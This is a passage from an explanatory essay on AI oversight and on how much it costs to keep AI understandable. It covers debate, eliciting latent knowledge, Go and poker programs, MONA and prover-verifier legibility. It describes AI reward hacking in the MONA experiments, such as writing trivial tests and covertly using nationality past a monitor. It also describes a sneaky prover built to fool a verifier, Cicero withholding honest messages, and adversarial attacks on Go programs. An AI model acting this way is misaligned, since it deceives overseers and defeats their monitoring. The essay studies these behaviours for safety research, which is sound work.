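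In the prime number example, suppose exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. The estimator can say that exactly one claim is false, with each equally likely to be it. Each claim is then 90% likely to be true, but the whole argument has no chance of being right. The prover can't find the false claim either. If she picks a claim at random, it is probably true, so his estimate was off by only 0.1. If she divides that claim in the same way, the next error will be at most 0.01. She earns almost nothing, so the liar no longer has an advantage.

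The main theorem shows that an honest estimator can do this against any dishonest prover, on average, with not much more computing power than the prover has. In the proof, each additional claim per round multiplies the estimator's work by about eight, so each round can contain only a few claims. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined one condition. Three of the researchers found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version includes the correction.

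The condition, called stability, is that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the whole. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so the conclusion is at most four times as uncertain as each study. A proof whose ten steps must all be correct can be ten times as uncertain as each step, and one with 10,000 steps can be 10,000 times as uncertain.

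An honest prover is sure to win only if she finds a stable way to break down her argument. If she can't, she loses even though she is right. This keeps the method safe, but it also limits how far evaluation can replace understanding. An unaligned AI could act on a long, delicate argument that happens to be correct, while an aligned AI under this kind of oversight would have to find a more stable argument for the plan or give it up. The size of this disadvantage depends on how many of the best strategies rest only on delicate arguments, which nobody has measured.

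### Judges who can be talked into things

A false argument may also persuade a judge. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 written conversations. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people's views on British policy questions by 8.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

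AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much it says. AI systems wrote 294 words per message and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When limited to human length and speed, AI made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was wrong.

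That is a serious problem for any procedure where a person talks to one AI and then approves its plan. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a user who has already handed over a factory can't undo that by changing her mind months later.

The result is less damaging for debate, because Hackenburg and colleagues studied political attitudes and donations, not judgements with a known right answer, and nobody in the conversation argued the other side. The experiments of Kenton and Carro suggest that opposition helps, and word limits reduce the advantage of volume. Larger panels of judges might help too, but Carro and her co-authors found that in panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong answer did. In more varied panels,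 minorities with the wrong answer gave in more often.

### Knowledge that overseers cannot reach

Even honest debaters and careful judges may be unable to draw out everything an AI has learned. Christiano called the part they cannot reach inaccessible information, in a 2020 essay of that name. According to a summary in the Alignment Newsletter, information is accessible if people can check it directly or if a model they trained on other accessible information would also provide it correctly, and inaccessible otherwise. For example, a model trained to predict what will happen in a day may predict a month ahead equally well.

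Christiano's example is a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. Her words are accessible, because anyone can check the predictions against them. To predict them well, the model may have formed a detailed picture of what she is thinking. But people can't train it to report her thoughts correctly, because they have nothing to check the reports against. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the problem with a civilisation that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. Its scientists could train a model to predict the positions of the planets many days ahead, but they might learn nothing about gravity from it, even if it were extremely accurate.

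This is a problem for strategy-stealing because an unaligned AI can use such knowledge without reporting it to anyone. Suppose it has a plan that leads to many paperclips, and a similar plan would lead to human flourishing. If people or their AI can't recognise the second plan, its existence helps them little, just as the first player in Hex gains little from knowing that some winning strategy exists.

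The two sides may not be equally able to recognise plans that serve their goals. People can count paperclips, so they could train an AI to make them, and the AI could learn to use anything it knows that helps. Checking whether a plan will leave people safe, well informed and in control in ten years is much harder. An AI that learns only from results its overseers can check will get better at producing those results, but may leave the rest of its knowledge unused. Hubinger worries for a similar reason that AI will serve easily measured goals best.

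Inaccessible information also weakens Christiano's earlier answer to Dai about resources whose value the user doesn't recognise. That answer relied on preferences-on-reflection, which would give every resource its proper value. Dai asked whether the problem was that these preferences may themselves be inaccessible, and Christiano said yes. He also agreed that people have failed to build competitive aligned AI if unaligned AIs know that a resource is valuable and aligned AIs don't, or can't connect it with what their users want.

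The objection about understandable actions therefore still applies in a different form. An AI limited to actions people can evaluate has to give up any plan whose merits depend on knowledge that neither amplification nor debate can bring out. People could avoid this disadvantage by making sure that nobody acts on such knowledge or by finding another way to access it.

### Getting an AI to report what it knows

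Christiano was working at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) when Filan interviewed him in 2021. That December, ARC published a long report on the second option. ARC called the problem "eliciting latent knowledge". Latent knowledge is what a model has learned but does not state.

In ARC's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI may know that the diamond is gone because it can predict everything that happens in the vault, but the people watching still see what looks like a diamond. They would like to train a second component, the reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer truthfully when asked whether the diamond is still there.

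But people can train the reporter only on cases in which they know the answer. On those cases, a reporter that translates what the AI knows into plain language would do no better than one that works out what a human watching the camera would believe and says that. Their answers differ only when the human is wrong, and nobody can grade the answers in those cases.

Developers could try to favour the honest reporter by penalising complicated ones, hoping that translating the AI's concepts is simpler than modelling a human observer. That might work if the AI thinks about diamonds and vaults much as people do. If its concepts are very different from ours, translating them could be more complicated than predicting what people will say, and the penalty would favour the wrong reporter. More capable overseers also help only up to a point, since the second reporter can learn to imitate whatever they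 would conclude.

Nobody has a general solution. ARC has since rebuilt much of its technical agenda around an idea it calls the Matching Sampling Principle, over about 15 months. It reports progress on a series of concrete technical problems and a clearer view of the larger ones. The research is mathematical and ongoing, and developers can't yet use it to make a model report everything it knows.

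A smaller experiment shows that a model can learn to tell whether an answer is right and still be slow to learn to convince a judge, even where the answers are easy to check. Kenton and colleagues trained their critic in two further ways, using the true answers to the mathematics problems. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the weaker judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change, or too noisy, for the critic to learn from.

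## What do games show about strategies people cannot follow?

Programs have beaten the best human players at several games for years, and researchers can measure how much better the programs play. Games therefore offer evidence on two premises of Dai's objection: that people cannot learn some strategies even from a good teacher, and that those strategies are much better than the ones people can follow.

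### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game became the standard example of a superhuman idea. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone. Players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising AI behaviour by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), David Silver of DeepMind, who was at the match, recalls that Go players were so shocked they thought the operator might have made a mistake. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move.

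Silver called the move brilliant and credited it with winning the game, but later analysis is less favorable. In a 2025 forum post, *What was so great about Move 37?*, Biddulph asked for a full explanation and offered up to $100 for a very good one. He thought that a minimum standard of explainability might weaken AI only a little, because people seemed able to understand most strategies AI had discovered once someone explained them properly. Move 37 was the closest thing he knew to a counterexample.

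David Wu, the main developer of the Go program KataGo, replied that the move probably has no practical explanation in words. Its likely continuations are easy to see, but it is hard to judge whether the resulting positions will be good over the next 50 to 100 moves, and he thought neither people nor programs could settle that by calculation alone. A recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, so the program finds it by something like intuition. Wu expected that professionals who see the point of such moves today have mostly retrained their intuition by practising with programs, and could not put their reasons into words either.

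By Dai's definition, move 37 may therefore still not be understandable, even to people who would now play it. But it gave AlphaGo little advantage over other moves. Wu reported that modern programs' assessment of the game hardly changes during move 37 and the next few moves, and that both players had other moves that were about equally good. If AlphaGo had been unable to play move 37 because nobody could follow the reasons for it, it could have played another move and lost almost nothing.

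Wu's description of how programs usually win gives the objection more support, because their main advantage is in long-term judgement, the kind of decision that is hardest to explain. They often find moves that are very slightly better on average and that professionals might not consider, and these small gains add up over a game. Professionals can still occasionally outcalculate the best programs in sharp tactical fights, but Wu had never heard of anyone beating them through better long-term judgement.

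*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has reached an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that taught itself from the rules alone, reached 5,185. A gap of 1,285 points would mean that the human wins about one game in 1,600. But the human ratings are for people playing unaided, and a program restricted as in Dai's chess example should lose less often than they do, so the gap is an upper estimate of how much the restriction weakens a program.

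### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Move 37 was a single move that nobody had tried to teach. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) systematically searched the chess program AlphaZero for ideas that human players lacked and could learn.

When AlphaZero assesses a position, its neural network produces long lists of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a weighted sum of those numbers that is higher when the concept is present. They looked for sums that were consistently higher along the continuation AlphaZero preferred than along an inferior one it had considered. This method can find meaningless patterns as well as ideas that have no name, so the researchers applied two filters.

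The student in the teachability filter was an earlier version of AlphaZero. The researchers trained it on positions that illustrated a concept, then tested whether it chose the stronger version's moves in new positions of the same kind. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the novelty filter, they compared the network's internal representations of human games with those of AlphaZero's own games, and kept concepts that AlphaZero's games captured better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

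Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. They first solved a set of positions without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. Four players are too few to show how large the benefit is, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual puzzles. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), concludes that even the strongest human players can learn new ideas from a machine.

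The result counts against a strong version of Dai's objection, which says that people cannot learn anything new from a superhuman strategy. A player who had never used one of these ideas could apply it after seeing a few examples. But the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves, without an explanation in words, and the test measured whether they found the right move. In Biddulph's terms, this is evidence of procedural understanding. The grandmasters may also have worked out why the moves were good, as Dai's definition requires, but the test did not check this.

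The 97.6% is the share of concepts that a student program failed to learn. No human saw those concepts, so the figure does not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human understanding. Many of the concepts may have been accidental patterns with no influence on AlphaZero's play. Others may have been real ideas that the student needed more examples to learn, or that a person would have learned more easily. Some may be beyond human understanding, but the filter cannot separate these from the rest.

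The researchers taught the grandmasters only those AlphaZero concepts they had selected for being teachable, so the grandmasters' success does not show how much of AlphaZero's advantage a teacher could pass on. To find that out, researchers would have to measure how strongly AlphaZero plays when it uses only ideas that people have learned.

There is some reason to expect humans and machines to share a fair number of concepts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the internal representations of AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game. In Go, Silver says that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study. A machine's ideas are easier to explain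 in human terms when its concepts roughly match people's.

### Poker rules that fit in a player's head

Another way to make a superhuman strategy understandable is to compress it into a few rules. Poker is a clear example of why this is needed. In 2015, researchers needed up to 17 terabytes of storage to compute a near-perfect strategy for one simple two-player form of the game.

Ganzfried and Yusuf (2016), in *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies*, tried to find usable rules for a much smaller game. Two players each put 50 cents into the pot and receive one card from a deck numbered 1 to 10. Player 1 may bet up to $3. Player 2 then either folds, giving up the pot, or matches the bet, in which case the higher card wins. The odds of holding each card can change from deal to deal, so one player might be likely to hold high cards and the other middling ones. A computer can quickly find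 an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) for any given odds, but a person at the table cannot.

Ganzfried and Yusuf had a computer solve 100,000 versions of the game, then used 64,000 of them to train decision trees, which choose a bet by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. From a tree only four questions deep, they read off two rules:

- If your hand beats between 20% and 80% of the hands your opponent could have, bet nothing or almost nothing.
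- If your hand beats 95% of them, and at least a tenth of your opponent's possible hands are strong, bet everything.

Anyone can remember these. Deeper trees came closer to the equilibrium bets but had many more branches. A tree with four levels of yes-or-no questions has at most 16 endings, while one with 20 levels can have more than a million.

Ganzfried and Yusuf measured how far a tree's bets were from the equilibrium bets, but did not report how much money a player would lose by following the rules. They left the measurement of exploitability, or what a perfect opponent could win against a strategy, to future work. The two measures can differ widely, as one of their examples shows. Suppose Player 1 is equally likely to hold a 10 or a 1, and Player 2 always holds a middling card. In equilibrium, Player 1 bets $3 with every 10 and also bluffs with three quarters of the 1s. Player 2 then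 gains nothing by calling, and Player 1 wins an average of 87.5 cents from the $1 pot. If Player 1 bet only with the 10, Player 2 would learn to fold to every bet, and the average would fall to 50 cents. A rule that is right about strong hands but omits bluffing can therefore lose more than 40% of the winnings against an opponent who knows the rule, and neither of the two rules covers bluffing.

Later work improved the rules but did not settle how much players lose by following them. Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019), in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, reported a new simple rule that did significantly better than the best earlier one. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) still listed experiments with human players as future work.

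In *Domain-Level Explainability*, Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020) doubted that, for the most complex games, a simplified model of a superhuman strategy would preserve what made it superhuman. They argued from experience and had not measured this, and one of their own quotations suggests otherwise. After losing to OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2, a leading professional said that he and others now "pretty much just copy" its style of play. They may have copied only part of what made the program strong, but they found that part useful enough to adopt.

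### What people learned from stronger programs

Go is the largest test so far of teaching people superhuman strategies, because millions of people have been free to learn from superhuman Go programs since 2017. That year Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo and said that not a single human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". That version was itself far from perfect and lost 89 of 100 games to AlphaGo Zero a few months later, as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts.

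Human play did improve. *Computers and chess masters* summarises a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of players' moves was fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning appeared in early 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. To check whether the programs were the cause, Shin and colleagues looked at Go players serving in the South Korean army, who had no access to them. Those players did not improve significantly, while others did.

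In another study, from 2023, Shin and colleagues found that players also became more inventive. Between 2018 and 2021, their openings differed more from what others had played before, and the new moves tended to be better. This suggests that people did more than memorise the programs' usual sequences. Wu puts less weight on the openings, because a small early advantage matters between top programs but often makes little difference in human games, which swing so much later on. He guessed that players gained more from having a program point out their mistakes quickly and consistently.

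So teaching works, but most of the gain came within two years and the programs remained far ahead. This is consistent with the idea that people can absorb a superhuman player's best general ideas but not the thousands of small judgements that make up the rest of its advantage. It is not proof, because a player also has to remember what she learned and calculate under time pressure, while someone who only has to follow an AI's reasons for a move can take in more than she could use in a game.

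Poker players quickly adopted the idea of very large bets from a computer program. Professionals used to bet roughly between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, but Libratus, which defeated four top players in 2017, sometimes bet $10,000 into a pot of $100. Dharna and colleagues quote its co-creator, Noam Brown, who explained that experts had avoided huge bets because bad players make them for no reason. The experts at the match saw that these "overbets" worked, and overbets have since become much more common in high-stakes games. Brown added that they are effective only in the right situations and with the right balance of strong hands and bluffs. The idea is easy to explain, but players have to get the balance from a computer or from long practice with one.

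Libratus's opponents also had more information about it than humans could count on having about an unaligned AI they were competing with. At the end of every day, Brown's team gave them a record of all the cards the program had held, including those that would normally have stayed hidden. They still lost by a wide margin, so seeing everything a superhuman player did was not enough for them to steal its strategy in the time available.

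Sometimes people understand a strategy and decline to use it. In 2022, Meta's program Diplodocus played the board game Diplomacy, in which players command European powers, under rules that barred them from talking to one another. When playing Germany, normally a land power, it often built fleets and attacked Scandinavia, which left its border with France weakly defended. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, understood that this worked because most people playing France did not see a naval Germany as a threat and left it alone. He adopted some of Diplodocus's other ideas with good results, and suspected that its German opening would raise his average score too. But he would not play it in full, because he hated the thought of throwing away a game he might otherwise have done well in.

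An AI that needed Zijlstra's approval would have had to give up that opening, even though he could follow every reason for it. A restricted AI may therefore give up some strategies because its users are cautious, and better explanations would not remove that caution. Such caution is a mistake in a game scored over many rounds, but it is more defensible when people are risking something they can lose only once.

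### An amateur who beats the machines

One strategy against superhuman Go programs is simple enough for an amateur to learn. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, describe how they trained an AI for the sole purpose of beating KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. Its first method was to trick KataGo into ending the game too early. After the researchers blocked that with a hand-written rule, further training produced a more serious attack:

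1. The attacker lets KataGo build a group of stones that forms a closed ring.
2. KataGo treats the ring as almost impossible to capture, which is wrong.
3. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring.
4. KataGo recognises the danger only when it is too late to save the stones.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that an attacking program won 96% of its games against KataGo when KataGo simulated 4,096 moves before each turn, a superhuman level, and 72% when KataGo simulated 10 million. The attacker simulated only 600. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an amateur Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won convincingly against a range of superhuman programs, including versions of KataGo and Leela Zero that he beat repeatedly.

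KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this made the attack harder but did not eliminate it. The researchers adapted the earlier attacker, and the new version won 65% of games against KataGo's network of December 2023. In February 2024, KataGo's developers began training it on positions from that attack too. The researchers then found another version, using a larger ring, that beat the network of May 2024. This version won 56% of games even when KataGo simulated 65,536 moves per turn.

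This is the most favourable example for applying the strategy-stealing argument to an AI limited to actions humans can understand. The AI's users could follow the whole plan, and it beat a rival that no human could have outplayed by ordinary means. The example also supports the defence that good strategies can be hard to find but easy to teach, since people had played against strong programs for years without noticing the weakness that an AI found.

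The attacker had unusually favourable conditions, though. It could practise indefinitely against a fixed copy of KataGo, which did not change its play after losing. Humans might not have a copy of an unaligned AI to practise on, and a capable rival might notice a repeated trick and stop falling for it. The strategy also depends on a particular blind spot, so it gives no general advantage. An unaligned AI could search for blind spots too, and Gleave and colleagues warn that these may include flaws in the AI assistants that help score its behaviour.

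### Where games stop being a guide

Go, chess and poker have fixed rules and undisputed results, and players can test a doubtful move by having a program play on from it. Players could therefore come to trust moves like AlphaGo's move 37 without an explanation. Andrulis and colleagues note that in the real world, a representative test of a complex strategy is often impossible, and a decisive step may look like a loss long before its benefits appear.

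In other respects, games probably make the restriction look more harmful than it would be. Both sides start with equal forces and only relative performance counts, so a slight but steady advantage wins nearly every time. Under Christiano's assumptions, humans would instead begin with most of the resources.

Most games also leave out the danger that makes people want explanations, because a program that wins gains no power outside the game. Diplomacy comes a little closer to including it, because players depend on one another's good faith. In the full version, they negotiate in ordinary language, and Meta's program Cicero was designed to send messages that matched its real plans. Zijlstra observed that when an honest message would have hurt its position, Cicero often sent nothing. On the next turn it might apologise for not seeing the other player's message in time, and that player would often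 forgive it and keep cooperating.

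## What does keeping AI understandable cost in language models?

Language models write software, solve mathematics problems and draw up plans in ordinary language, so they are closer than game programs to the kind of work that gains influence. Keeping such a model understandable can put its users at a disadvantage in three ways. The model may take worse actions, because some good ones are too hard for people to understand. It may act later, because people need time to catch up. A person or machine also has to put effort into explaining its actions. Researchers have measured parts of these disadvantages, but none of their studies measures competition for influence. The studies report scores on small programming and mathematics tasks, or count changes to a company's software, and it is unclear how worse results on those measures would translate into lost money or power.

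### Training an AI to plan only as far as its overseer can follow

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tested a training method that gives an AI no incentive to learn plans its overseer can't follow. It is the experiment closest to Dai's restriction. Biddulph, who also asked what was so great about move 37, was one of the researchers.

The method is a change to reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows from it. In situation *s*, the AI learns to choose the action *a* with the highest value of

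reward(*s*, *a*) + expected total of later rewards

This can teach the AI long plans that no human understands. Some may be brilliant, but others may earn the reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it, which researchers call reward hacking.

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the second term:

reward(*s*, *a*) + approval(*s*, *a*)

Approval is how much the overseer expects an action to help with the rest of the task. She estimates this without seeing the results. The AI can still learn to take actions whose benefits come later, but only if she can foresee those benefits.

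Suppose an AI manages a shop's stock. On Monday it can either order umbrellas or sign a contract that seems pointless to the overseer. Neither earns anything that day. By Friday, the umbrellas would bring in £4,000 and the contract £10,000. The overseer expects £3,000 from the umbrellas and nothing from the contract. After enough trials, ordinary reinforcement learning would train the AI to sign the contract, and MONA would train it to order the umbrellas. If the contract is a clever trade, MONA costs the shop £6,000. If the £10,000 exists only because the contract lets the AI falsify the accounts, MONA prevents a fraud that the overseer would not have noticed.

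Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about these incentives using a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An AI has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such chains run through every later state of the world. Under MONA, later rewards don't count towards the present action, so the AI gains nothing by arranging the future in ways the overseer doesn't value.

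The AI still has an incentive to make the overseer approve of its current action, for example by flattering her. The theorem also covers only the incentives that this training creates. An AI might find an opaque plan by luck, or follow one because of something it learned earlier. MONA is therefore weaker than the restriction in Dai's objection, which rules out such plans.

### Three tests against ordinary reinforcement learning

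The researchers compared the two methods in three artificial environments where an AI could cheat by taking an early step that made a later reward easier to get. In the two environments with language models, both methods used the same rewards, so any difference in results came from how far ahead each method counted rewards during training.

In the first environment, a Gemini model had to write ten tests for a program and then write the program. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. The program's score depended on how many of the AI's own tests it passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the AI learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. For example, if the task is to recognise triangles with two equal sides, ten tests that all use such triangles are correct, and a program that always answers "yes" passes them. The AI earned high rewards, but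 its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. The MONA version earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

In the second, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then used only the summary to accept or reject the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although its summaries almost never set off the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its accuracy fell sharply. The same change made no difference to the MONA version, which scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

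The third environment was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The AI earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The designers wanted it to push in one box, after which the camera would end the game. An AI that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed in both. The MONA version, which looked one step ahead and otherwise relied on approval, pushed in only one. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the AI needed to plan somewhat further ahead to do well. Even with large errors, they found a planning distance at which the AI did the task without cheating.

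In the programming and camera tests, the rewards MONA missed came from cheating, so its users lost nothing they wanted. The loan test is closer to Dai's worry. Nationality predicted the right decision in that data, so a lender who ignored the ban on using it would have made fewer mistakes than one who obeyed. Most people would accept that loss of accuracy, but it is still a competitive disadvantage.

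The researchers also built an environment in which two AIs bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the AIs to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to teach each one to bid up to its limit. Both methods taught the AIs to bid up to their limits, so the experiment could not show how much the restriction disadvantages a competitor. The researchers also did not test a MONA bidder against an ordinary one.

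### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues accept that an AI trained with MONA will "almost by definition" earn less measured reward than one trained ordinarily. Their example is move 37, which would be difficult or impossible to teach with MONA because its merit surprised human experts. They suggest the method for much more capable AI, or where even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable. They don't recommend it for current systems, whose mistakes people can mostly still notice and correct.

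Two further theorems relate the loss to the overseer's foresight. If the approval for each chess move were a certain grandmaster's true chance of winning if she took over after it, a program that always chose the move with the highest approval would play at least as well as she does. If the approval were a perfect player's chance of winning instead, the program would play perfectly. Both results assume exact estimates and successful training, but they suggest that better foresight, perhaps with help from amplification or debate, would reduce the loss from MONA.

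The overseer can estimate approval in several ways, which the researchers rank roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. She imagines finishing the task herself and approves actions that would help her do it.
2. She predicts how useful an action will be if the AI carries on, without seeing what it does next.
3. She asks a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen.
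4. She finishes the task herself, in a simulation or in reality, and scores the action by the result.
5. The AI finishes the task in a simulation, and she scores the action by the result.
6. The AI finishes the task in the real world, and she scores the action by the result. This is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

The first two methods limit the AI to actions whose benefits the overseer can see for herself, which is close to what Dai meant by understandable. The third allows any action that some procedure can score, even if the overseer can't understand it. This brings back some of the danger, since traders in a prediction market might foresee that a loan summary will score highly because it hides the applicant's nationality, and bid up the price without telling the overseer why.

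In the loan environment, the researchers tested a variant of MONA that bases approval on results. An unchanging copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and its score served as the approval. The AI again learned to pass on the nationality. An overseer who approved of an action because it led to a win would also reward any cheating that produced the win, so MONA has to exclude results, even though they are some of the best evidence for a surprising action.

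MONA's main drawback is that the AI takes worse actions. Approval also takes effort, and the overseer may have to judge many steps because each must be small enough to assess accurately. But most of this work happens during training, so a research team could take months to assess a sample of actions without slowing down the finished AI.

### The price of a solution that people can check

Developers can also train an AI to present its work so that people can check it easily. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems. They call a solution legible if its reasoning is clear and easy to check.

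The researchers first trained a model only to get the right answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several different ways, and later in training its solutions became largely unintelligible. People had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. They judged the early solutions reliably but were slower and less accurate with the later ones. Rewarding only correct answers was enough to make the model's reasoning harder to follow, even though nobody had trained it to be obscure.

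The researchers then trained two models against each other in a prover-verifier game:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A large model, the prover, plays one of two roles. As the helpful prover, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As the sneaky prover, it earns rewards for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
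3. Developers add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples, train a new verifier, and repeat the process.

As the rounds went on, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people became faster and more accurate at checking its solutions. By the end, its solutions were as legible as those of the original model, and far more of them were correct. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at 20 percentage points, with 60% of problems solved instead of 80%.

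The method worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training with the method became unstable and produced weak provers whose work was hard to follow. With equal computing power, the prover was accurate, but its work was still hard to follow. Better training settings might have helped in both cases, but Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the prover's work. If so, the legibility tax could grow as AI becomes more capable relative to whoever checks it.

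A gap of 20 points would be a serious handicap, but much of it may come from requiring the prover to work out the answer and convince the verifier in the same solution. Kim and Lee split these tasks between two models. They trained a solver only to get correct answers, and a translator to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a weaker verifier could check, while keeping the same answer.

The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the translator's versions got 56.9%. A model that Kim and Lee trained in roughly the original way got only 22.3%. The translator therefore removed almost all of the loss in accuracy. But a second model had to write a second solution to every problem, so users would need more computing power and time to get legible solutions.

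The experiment used small, old models, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They note that their version of the original method gave the model no chance to reason before writing its proof, which could explain part of its poor result. Both this experiment and the original used problems with known answers. Developers who want an AI to find strategies that no human knows would not have an answer key to train the verifier with.

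A translation may also leave out how the solver reached its answer. This is harmless for a sum, because a valid calculation proves the answer however the solver found it, but it is more dangerous for a business plan. An AI might recommend a supplier because the contract would give the AI more control, and a translator could then write a sound argument for that supplier based on its low prices. The overseer would understand the argument but wouldn't learn why the AI recommended the supplier.

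### Keeping the written reasoning readable

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, the chain of thought, can reveal why a model chose an action, so developers have people or other models monitor it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists readability as one of five conditions that such monitoring depends on, and warns that a model's language may drift until the text is no longer readable.

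*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes testing whether a human could follow a model's written reasoning. It treats the result as a lower bound on monitorability, because an advanced AI monitor might follow reasoning that a human can't. The test would warn developers early if readability declined. It does not measure whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning, or how much better the model would perform if nobody needed to read the text. In September 2026, OpenAI reported lower monitorability for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

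To measure how much performance a model loses by keeping its reasoning readable, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in that requirement and compare them. The readable model might reach worse answers, or the same answers more slowly. If it needed 3,000 words where the other needed the equivalent of 1,000, and both wrote 100 words a second, it would take 30 seconds instead of 10, which could be long enough to lose every trade in a fast-moving market.

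In the loan experiment, penalising the model for mentioning nationality did not stop it from using nationality when the rest of its training rewarded it for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that developers who include a monitor's verdict in the reward should not use ordinary long-horizon training unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning. Developers who want reasoning they can trust may therefore also have to give up either training on long-term results or correcting the model whenever the monitor flags a problem, though both are useful.

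### Proofs that a computer checks

For some kinds of work, people can avoid most of these drawbacks by checking the result without understanding it. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs precisely enough that a computer can check every step. If the check succeeds, the theorem follows from its assumptions.

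Someone still has to understand what the theorem states, and it can be easy to misread. Lean's usual arithmetic for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on has no negative numbers, and 3 − 5 equals 0, so a theorem that uses subtraction may not mean what a reader expects. A theorem's assumptions can also contradict each other, for example by requiring a whole number to be both even and odd. Any conclusion follows from such assumptions, so Lean will accept the proof even though the theorem applies to nothing. Finding the contradiction requires a person or another program to examine the assumptions.

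This still greatly reduces the human effort. A mathematician might need an hour to study a half-page statement and its definitions, but months to study a 200-page proof. The model can still use any argument that Lean accepts, however strange, though it has to write the argument out in full detail.

The check covers only the manuscripts with Lean proofs. OpenAI said that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026). Mathematicians have to check those results in the usual way, and checking a few hundred difficult papers at once would take a long time.

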